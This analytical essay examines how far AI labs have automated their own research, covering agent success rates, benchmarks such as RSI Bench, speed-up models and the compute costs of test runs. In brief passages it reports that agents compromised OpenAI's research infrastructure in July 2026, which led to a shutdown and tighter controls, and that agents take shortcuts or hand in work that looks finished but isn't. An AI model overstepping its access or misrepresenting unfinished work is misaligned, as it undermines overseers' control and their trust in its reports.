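On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work "under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had used its own metrics to judge this.

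The claim is reasonable if "under human direction" allows for plenty of help. It would be hard to defend for an intern working alone, because OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate without help on tasks that take humans four to eight hours rose only from 13% to 35% between March and October. The number of chips is also hard to reconcile with the original promise. If agents use about 5% of 480,000 H100-equivalents, they run on about 24,000, although the promise may have included the chips for the intern's experiments.

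The 2028 target is a different kind of system, which Fortune describes as an automated researcher that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says it would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), and reports "strong progress" towards it. Neither target includes the number of copies that will run, so OpenAI could meet the 2028 goal with 50 copies per human researcher or with 5,000.

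Other companies have published less definite goals. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark, who works at Anthropic, notes that Anthropic is publishing research on automated alignment researchers and that Google DeepMind wants to automate alignment research "when feasible". Among start-ups, Recursive Superintelligence has raised $500 million to automate AI research.

Dean Ball predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in early 2026, that within a year or two each frontier lab's effective workforce would grow from single-digit thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Ball also wrote that OpenAI planned to have hundreds of thousands of research interns, but this appears to misread OpenAI's target, in which the hundreds of thousands referred to chips.

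Ball's forecast looks accurate so far if it is judged by the number of agents. With 2,000 researchers, OpenAI runs 11,400 agent-workdays a day, which is just into the tens of thousands. A rise to 200,000 would mean 100 agents per researcher, a ratio the published trend would reach in the summer of 2027. But Ball wrote of an *effective* workforce, and OpenAI's survey of what staff would trade for their agents suggested that each researcher's agents were worth about two thirds of a colleague. By that measure, 2,000 researchers with agents are equivalent to about 3,300 without them, still in the single-digit thousands.

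Ball also expects people to keep arguing over how to divide chips. Staff have to persuade managers to fund one research direction over another, which Ball thinks will be much harder to automate than coding.

### Three paths to the end of 2029

The paths below are illustrations, not forecasts. They start from a ratio of 5.7 to 1 in October 2026 and keep the number of human researchers at 2,000. In the middle and high paths, the ratio rises with the lab's compute spending and the share of that spending that goes to agents, and falls if each agent-workday becomes more expensive. In the low path, people's time limits the ratio instead.

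| Path | Assumptions | Ratio at end of 2029 | Agent-workdays per day | Cost per year at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Each agent-workday still needs 20 minutes of a researcher's time | 24 to 1 | 48,000 | $7 billion |
| Middle | Compute spending doubles every year; agents' share of it quadruples; an agent-workday still costs $420 | 210 to 1 | 420,000 | $64 billion |
| High | Compute spending doubles every year; agents' share rises tenfold; the cost of an agent-workday falls by two thirds a year | 18,000 to 1 | 35 million | $160 billion |

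On the low path, a researcher who spends an entire eight-hour day instructing and checking agents can handle 24 agent-workdays, and extra chips wouldn't raise that limit. The low path would occur if agents kept handing in work that looks finished but isn't. The published trend would reach 24 to 1 by about March 2027, so growth would have to stop soon for this path to hold. New safety restrictions could also hold the ratio down. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after agents compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service with tighter controls.

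On the middle path, a researcher would have a little over two minutes for each agent-workday, so agents would have to check most of one another's work. They already do some of this when one agent directs several subagents. The path assumes that labs keep using their efficiency gains for more capable agents, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2026, and that spending grows more slowly than it does now. Anthropic's compute bill is rising fourfold a year from an annual rate of about $40 billion, and at that pace it would pass $3 trillion a year by the end of 2029.

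The high path comes close to Chan and colleagues' estimate and requires nearly all of their assumptions to hold. Agents would need expert-level skill and almost no individual supervision, and they would use about half of the lab's inference compute. The path also assumes that prices fall by two thirds, or threefold, each year, which is slower than the five- to 13-fold annual fall measured for a fixed level of performance. A lab could achieve the threefold fall by deciding at some point that its agents were good enough and running more of them instead of better ones.

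The middle of the three paths requires the least change from how labs behaved in 2026. Its most doubtful assumption is that agents will need so little checking.

All three ratios would also change with the number of human researchers. If the lab on the middle path cut its research staff to 1,000 and kept the same agents, its ratio would rise to 420 to 1 even though the agents did no more work. Clark sees a better than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to do AI research and development with no human involvement. If a lab ran its research that way, the ratio could not be calculated because there would be no human workdays, and it would be more useful to track the number of agents and the compute they use.

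## What agents can do alone, and how the remaining human work limits the gain

A researcher can direct hundreds of agents only if the agents finish most of their work without help. OpenAI's agents now finish, without help, nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But in mid-2026, when outside researchers gave agents a whole research question and most of a week to answer it, the agents failed. People have to do whatever agents can't, and the time this takes limits how much faster a researcher can work.

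### How often agents finish delegated tasks

OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate on tasks that take humans two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. On tasks that take four to eight hours, it reached 35%.

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. The figures in the table come from OpenAI, except the two for technical questions and environments, which come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

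| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

So coding agents are least reliable at some kinds of coding. Working on inference code is probably harder than watching a training run for known signs of trouble, because the code has to be fast as well as correct and fit into a large existing system. TechRadar gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

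As noted earlier, some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The estimates may also leave out the work that is hardest to judge. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify sessions as successes or failures, and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. If the November figures also exclude such sessions, they mostly describe work that someone can check soon afterwards. Researchers can quickly test a bug fix, for example, but may need months to learn whether they were right to pursue one idea over another.

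An agent that needs help can still be useful. Between January and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who corrects one mistake may still save most of a day. But the researcher can't leave a long task unattended, since about two in three will need help.

Higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark suggest about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of this gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers. A specialist may be up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as shorter inside a lab. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of about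 three, which Naam attributes to real work being messier than benchmarks.

### Research with a score to improve

Agents do better on problems where a program can score each attempt. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports tests of 13 frontier models on 45 such problems from ten areas of AI development, ranging from choosing training data to making inference cheaper. About 60 AI researchers contributed the problems to the benchmark, which Scale AI published on December 2.

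In each task, the agent starts with code, data and a working solution, called the baseline, and has up to 12 hours of H100 time to improve it. It can check its progress as often as it likes, but its score comes from a hidden test:

score = (result − baseline) ÷ (best possible result − baseline)

On one task, for example, the baseline solves 11% of the problems. An agent that reaches 74% has closed 63 of the 89 percentage points between the baseline and 100%, or 71% of the gap.

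Each model attempted every task three times. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training tasks, no model closed more than 6.2% on average. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". Their conclusion fits the narrow sense of the term, in which AI develops its own successor, better than the broad sense, in which AI contributes to that work.

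A score of 29.7% can't be read as the share of AI research that agents can do, because the best possible result is often out of reach and the scale doesn't show what a human expert would achieve with the same 12 hours of computing. Reviewers also accepted only tasks that were still hard for frontier models, which keeps the scores low by design.

The pre-training score may be the most misleading. Some RSI Bench tasks measure loss, the size of a model's prediction errors, and count zero loss as perfect, which no model can reach when predicting the next word of a text. If the pre-training tasks are scored this way, an agent that cuts the loss from 3.0 to 2.85 scores only 5%, although labs usually need much more computing power to reduce loss by that much.

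Agents with more room to search have beaten people. In April 2026, as described earlier, Anthropic's agents far outscored two human researchers at using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several other cases. In one, Prime Intellect's agents beat the human baseline in a search for faster ways to train a small language model. This is pre-training research, the area in which RSI Bench scores are lowest, so the benchmark's small computing budget may partly explain those scores.

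In all these successes, people had already chosen the question and defined what counted as a better answer, so the agents could try hundreds of variations and keep whatever raised the score. Work of this kind is a real part of AI research, but Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development consists of it. If most frontier development does, agents are closer to automating the field than their record on open questions suggests.

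### Research without a fixed score

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test, which they call a shadow evaluation, for the other kind of research. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. Those researchers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The graders had spent months on the same questions.

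One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built to handle. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for GPUs (the chips used in experiments) and open web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the software around the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. The agents did better than experts had expected. Before seeing any results, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered this part of a survey thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

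The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the data paper 1, both clear rejections. In the data project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Nguyen and the other grader, David Africa, did find the agents' first ideas similar to their own and a few minor results interesting.

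The agents did not run short of time or money. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. According to the trade publication R&D World, the two runs used $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to run a different experiment.

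Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Members of the core team had publicly argued that recursive self-improvement is not imminent, and they disclosed this, according to R&D World. These factors are unlikely to have turned good papers into clear rejections, but the choice of questions could matter. Both questions required an original idea, and agents might do better on a modest extension of known work.

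Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, to see whether another model would do better. It made nearly all the same mistakes, but it spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused.

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at the AI conference ICLR. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Intology, another company, reported that a language conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

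These acceptances show that an AI system can sometimes produce a publishable paper, but they give little indication of how often. Developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Sakana's result is more informative than most because the company disclosed all three submissions. But workshops generally have lower standards than the main conference, and the shadow evaluation used the main conference's standard.

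### Judgment, and how far newer models have it

The agents in these tests failed mostly at choosing a direction, abandoning one that didn't work, and judging whether a result was good enough. Yi and Gosai saw similar problems even when agents had a score to guide them. The agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts. In early trials for *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems that follow on from published papers, agents often ended the session without a complete submission.

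METR has tested judgment more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported its latest results on November 20. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR found that abilities it could check automatically were still growing exponentially.

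A plausible explanation for this difference is that reinforcement learning needs a result to reward. That result is easy to get for a program, which can be tested, but hard to get for a research direction whose value may not be clear for a year.

Labs have since released better models than some of those tested. The shadow evaluation used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Into the Unknown* used models that were at the frontier in August, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. On RSI Bench, which includes the strongest public models of December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7%, compared with 24.9% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Agents might therefore do better in a new shadow evaluation, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to run with newer models.

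Outsiders may find it hard to run such tests. Anthropic limits what Fable 5 will do on frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't give it the full task. Instead, they asked it to repair the software that had guided the failed agents. Fable 5 put too much weight on a single example and left the underlying problems in place, much as the agents had done in their own research. This is weak evidence that a stronger model does not automatically have better research judgment.

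### The limit from speeding up part of a job

Suppose agents make most of a researcher's work faster but can't help with the rest. If *f* is the share of working time that agents speed up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The part that agents can't help with still takes 1 − *f* of the original time, while the rest now takes *f*/*s*.

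Suppose a project needs 40 hours of a researcher's time. Agents can do 32 hours of that work, or 80%, ten times faster, so that part takes 3.2 hours. The rest, choosing the question and judging the results, still takes the researcher eight hours. The project now needs 11.2 hours, so the researcher speed-up is 40 ÷ 11.2, or about 3.6. Even if the agents' part took no time, the researcher would still need eight hours, so the speed-up could not exceed 5.

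| Share that agents speed up | Speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | If it is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When agents already do their part quickly, making them faster adds little. If agents cover 80% of the work, making them 100 times faster instead of ten times raises the researcher speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. If they stay ten times faster but cover 95% of the work instead of 80%, the speed-up rises from 3.6 to 6.9.

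Failed attempts reduce *s*, because someone has to notice the failure and deal with it. Imagine that a task takes a person three hours, that instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and that the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. With a success rate of 23%, the task takes an average of

0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours

and the agent saves only 11 minutes. With a success rate of 46%, the average is 2.12 hours, and the agent saves 53 minutes. Doubling the success rate therefore more than quadruples the time saved. Even so, the researcher is only 1.4 times faster on such tasks. At 79%, the rate for monitoring training runs, the speed-up would be about 2.7.

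The half hour is an invented figure. The example is pessimistic in assuming that failed work is worthless, but optimistic in assuming that half an hour is enough to catch every mistake. It may be enough for a crashed program, but a subtle error in an experiment can take longer to find than the experiment took to run.

### Why the human share can shrink

The upper limit of 5 in the example applies only while people must do 20% of the work. If better models cut that share to 10%, the limit doubles to 10, and the speed-up with agents that are ten times faster rises from 3.6 to 5.3. If agents could do everything, the limit would disappear.

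Agents have been taking over more of the work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, agents have even begun to contribute some of the ideas. Infobae reports that the company's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea, but the idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

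That is a small number of interviews, and researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. OpenAI's staff also complained about the agents' research judgment, but one of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

In the 40-hour project, human judgment took eight hours, or 20% of the time, before agents were used. It still takes eight hours, but that is now 71% of the 11.2 hours remaining. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to fill more and more of researchers' time. A lab could see its staff spend nearly all day on judgment and wrongly conclude that automation had stalled, even though agents were doing more than ever.

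How much further the human share falls depends largely on whether labs can train models to judge research. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluation are a hopeful sign for the labs, since they recognised faults that the agents couldn't fix. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, a lab could use their verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, much as it now uses code tests. But both papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the reviewers judge well or would reject nearly everything.

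The human work can also grow, because more output needs more checking. The Rundown AI reports that in October, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. If agents produce candidate improvements to AI models at a similar rate, labs may have to spend more time replicating and reviewing them.

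### What eight times as much code implies

Nobody outside the labs can observe *f* and *s* directly. In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to infer how much Anthropic's researchers had sped up from the company's reported eightfold rise in merged code. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had probably made them more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

Kwa's simplest model divides a researcher's work into code and everything else:

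output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

That is above the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law gives when agents speed up half the job. Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In Kwa's model, more of one can partly make up for less of the other. For instance, a researcher with plentiful code might test ten variations of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

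Kwa argues against the assumption that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If it did, a researcher who spent half the day coding, and whose coding became instant, could spend the whole day on the other work and get twice as much of it done. Twice as much research would need twice as much code, and any more would be useless, so people who use their time well would never write eight times as much.

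The result changes little with how easily code can substitute for other work. Economists call this ease the elasticity of substitution. Kwa calculated what an eightfold rise in code would imply at different values of this elasticity.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
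| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers shift their time away from coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if coding has become enormously faster, which frees many hours for other work. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller gain per hour is enough to produce the same amount of code. These effects almost cancel out, so the overall gain in research is similar in both cases.

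Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and got between 2.33 and 2.66. The overall estimate is about 2.5, assuming that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times faster, the figure of 2.83 would become 3.22.

The main objection, raised earlier, is that lines of code are a poor measure of research. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4 and Kwa's range to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was only 2.5 times the old level.

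Some of the extra code is also worth much less per line than code someone would have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and code that redoes all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Some of Anthropic's code goes into products for customers, and more product code doesn't make its researchers faster.

With β at one half, the speed-up exceeds 2 only if Anthropic is producing more than four times as much useful research code. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is worth almost nothing, eight times the code amounts to about 2.7 times as much useful code, and the speed-up is 1.6. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, β would be one third, and even an eightfold increase in useful code would give a speed-up of exactly 2.

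Kwa's argument against fixed proportions has the same weakness, because Kwa takes the eightfold increase as evidence that researchers have a use for that much code. The increase could equally mean that they write code they don't need, because writing it takes little effort, is enjoyable or is visible to managers. Kwa accepts that people may misjudge this. In the 2025 experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do now.

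A researcher speed-up of around 2 therefore seems plausible for Anthropic in mid-2026, but the code figures are also consistent with 1.6 or 3. Records of how much of their time its researchers now spend coding would narrow the range, because each row of Kwa's table implies a different share.

Even the higher figures would not make AI progress two or three times faster, because progress also depends on compute for experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up equals the researcher speed-up raised to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, a researcher speed-up of 2.83 would make research and development 1.77 times faster overall, and doubling the overall pace would take a researcher speed-up of about 3.5.

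## What it costs to test an improvement

An agent can write the code for a new training method in minutes, but the lab still has to train models to find out whether the method works. The number of ideas a lab can use therefore depends on what those test runs cost and how well cheap runs predict the results of expensive ones.

### How labs go from small runs to large ones

When a lab compares models with and without a new method at several sizes, it relies on a regularity in their loss, or prediction error. Part of the loss is irreducible, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest tends to follow a *scaling law*:

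reducible loss = k ÷ C^α

Here C is the number of operations used in training, and researchers fit k and α to their small runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an α of 0.093 for small Transformers. At that value, 100 times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 35%. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so researchers can draw the line through their small runs and extend it to the model they want to build.

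Such extrapolations can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. But that prediction was for one fixed method, whereas a lab testing an idea has to know whether the new method's line will stay below the old one. If the new method lowers k, it saves the same proportion of compute at every size, so a small run measures the saving well. If it raises α, it may make little difference in small runs but a great deal of difference in large ones.

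### Telling a gain from noise

Two runs of the same code end with slightly different losses, because the parameters start from different random values and the data may arrive in a different order. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.005 between identical runs, and a new method lowers it by 0.005 on average. A lab that trains one model with each method will pick the wrong method about a quarter of the time.

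Repeating the runs helps, but slowly. If σ is the standard deviation between identical runs and the lab trains n models with each method, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). For a gain of d to reach two standard errors, a common threshold, the lab needs

n = 8σ² ÷ d²

runs of each method. In the example, that means eight of each, or 16 in all. A gain half as large needs 64. The lab can save a lot by reusing the old method's runs for many ideas. Once it knows the old method's average loss precisely, four runs of the new method are enough in the example.

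A lab with many agents will see more flukes because it can test more ideas. About 2.3% of worthless ideas pass a two-standard-error test by luck, so a team that tests 100 of them gets about two false alarms, while agents that test a million get about 23,000. Repeating the small tests on those 23,000 would leave around 500. The flukes are therefore manageable if the lab repeats the small tests before trying any idea at a larger size.

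### The price of one run

A standard approximation gives the computing needed to train a model:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations. An H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision common in training, but achieves less in practice. At 40% utilisation, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run takes 83 hours on one chip or about ten hours on eight. Denain and Wu assume that an hour on such a chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00, and the table uses $2.

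| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost | Runs per year on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 83 | $170 | 10.5 million |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 8,300 | $17,000 | 105,000 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 830,000 | $1.7 million | 1,050 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 83 million | $170 million | 10 |

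Each run in the table costs 100 times as much as the one above it, because parameters and tokens both rise tenfold. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $480 million in total, which would pay for nearly three million runs of the smallest size.

The true costs may be somewhat higher. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training, and at 25% the smallest run takes 135 chip-hours and costs $270. Newer chips shorten the runs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53 H100s, so one GB200 could do the 83-hour run in 33 hours. The GB200 also costs more per hour, so the cost falls by less than the time.

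At list prices, an agent-workday at OpenAI costs about $420, two and a half times as much as the smallest run, which costs $170. But list prices include the company's profit, while the $170 covers only chips. If running a model costs 15% of its list price, as Anthropic's accounts suggest, an agent-workday costs about $63. The smallest run then costs as much as 2.6 agent-workdays, the four repeats in the example as much as 11, and a single 10-billion-parameter run as much as 265. At those prices, a lab should be willing to spend many agent-workdays deciding which larger runs are worth doing.

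Some useful tests are far smaller. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a program in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. The agent trains the model for five minutes on one chip, keeps the edit if the loss falls, and then tries another. It runs about 12 tests an hour at 17 cents each, or $16 for eight hours, so running the agent may well cost more than its experiments. A loop like this can also keep edits that do nothing, since an edit needs only one lucky run to pass.

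### Tests of reinforcement learning

Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20%.

Suppose a lab tests a new reward scheme on a model with 10 billion parameters, and the model generates 8 billion tokens of attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so the test takes 6.4 × 10^20 operations in total. At 10% utilisation, it uses 1,800 chip-hours and costs $3,600. At the 40% assumed for pre-training, the same operations would cost about $890.

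The lab also can't shrink these tests as freely. One researcher in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Training can't reinforce good answers until the model sometimes produces them. Extra chips don't always save time either. If each attempt is a programming task that takes the model an hour, each round of attempts takes at least an hour.

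### How labs divide their chips

A pool of 100,000 H100s could do about 10 million of the smallest runs in a year. If a million agents shared the pool, each would get ten of these runs a year. If they used it for runs with 10 billion parameters instead, about ten agents would have to share each run. Frontier labs have larger pools, but they don't disclose the sizes.

The best evidence for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI, which cites news reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI attributes only about a sixth of that to the final runs of released models. The rest includes "derisking runs", which a lab does to prepare for a final run. It therefore covers some very expensive tests as well as many cheap ones, in proportions that outsiders don't know.

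OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, when about half of its compute went to research and development. Half of the compute it had at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 870,000 H100s. If a tenth of that half was still used for final training runs, the equivalent of nearly 790,000 H100s was left for tests, synthetic data and unreleased models. Based on its accounts for the first half of 2026, Anthropic appears to favour research more heavily than OpenAI does.

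Companies behind the frontier should need fewer tests, because they can copy methods that others have already paid to test. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that MiniMax fits it, since it spends a much larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, gives one guess at how automation would change the division of compute. In it, the leading lab uses 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data and only 5–10% for running its AI researchers. At the end of 2025, 35% of OpenAI's stock was about 610,000 H100-equivalents. The table divides the runs a pool of that size could do in a year among different numbers of agents, where one agent means one agent-workday used per day.

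| Agents | Where the number comes from | Runs per agent, 1 billion parameters | Runs per agent, 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,400 | OpenAI in October 2026, if it has 2,000 researchers | 5,600 | 56 |
| 420,000 | The middle path for the end of 2029 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 1 million | A round number | 64 | 0.6 |
| 20 million | Chan and colleagues' estimate of capacity | 3 | 0.03 |

At OpenAI's current number of agents, small runs are plentiful, and each agent could have a run with 10 billion parameters about once a week. With 20 million agents, more than 30 would have to share one such run a year. All the figures understate how many runs are possible, because OpenAI's pool of chips has grown since the end of 2025 and will have grown much more by 2029. But the number of tests per agent rises only if the number of chips grows faster than the number of agents, and in 2026 the number of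 agents grew much faster.

OpenAI's September report calls compute a "gating factor" for progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Agents may have helped, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly, so the increase doesn't show how many more experiments could have been run on the same chips. OpenAI's staff also seem to value compute highly. To keep their coding agents, the median survey respondent would give up a larger share of the team's headcount than of its compute.

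### Whether small tests predict large results

Labs could test nearly everything at $170 a run if small runs were always reliable, but they aren't. The best evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to explain an earlier estimate of progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

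Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and removed one innovation at a time, then measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over the LSTM, the network design that the Transformer replaced, but models with all the changes were only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. A lab therefore has to test improvements in combination as well as separately, and ten changes that can each be on or off make 1,024 possible combinations.

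The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, and the gap widened as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 levels of compute gives an early form of the Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

They also found that correcting an early scaling law produced a gain that grows with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from relatively small runs that labs should use most of their additional compute for more parameters rather than more text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow equally, a recipe known as Chinchilla scaling. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's runs. By 2023 the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain, if labs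 had been following the earlier advice.

These two changes together make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, a modern Transformer and one without four later refinements improved at almost the same rate as they grew, so a small test would have measured the benefit of those refinements about right. Small tests seem dependable for ordinary improvements but less so for the rare ones that matter most. Some methods might even make small models worse and large models better, and a lab would miss them if it discarded every idea that failed at one billion parameters.

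Much of this depends on extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. It quotes gains of 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 from an earlier version of the study, so the advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, it would reach about 13,000-fold at 10^23 operations. If it only doubled with each tenfold increase, it would reach 2,400-fold. The study's total also fell from more than 20,000-fold in the version Epoch AI describes to 3,360-fold in the current one, partly because the two totals refer to different amounts of compute.

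Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had also looked for changes in the slope of scaling laws and found them negligible. But they fitted a statistical model to the results of published systems, and newer systems tend to be bigger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger scale. The controlled comparison is stronger evidence on whether the slope can change, although it provides little evidence about the exact size of the gain in frontier models.

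The largest gap in the evidence is on training data. Epoch AI thinks most software progress may come from better training data, partly because capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so their evidence does not cover ideas such as saving the hardest documents for late in training. Nobody has shown publicly whether small tests of such ideas are reliable.

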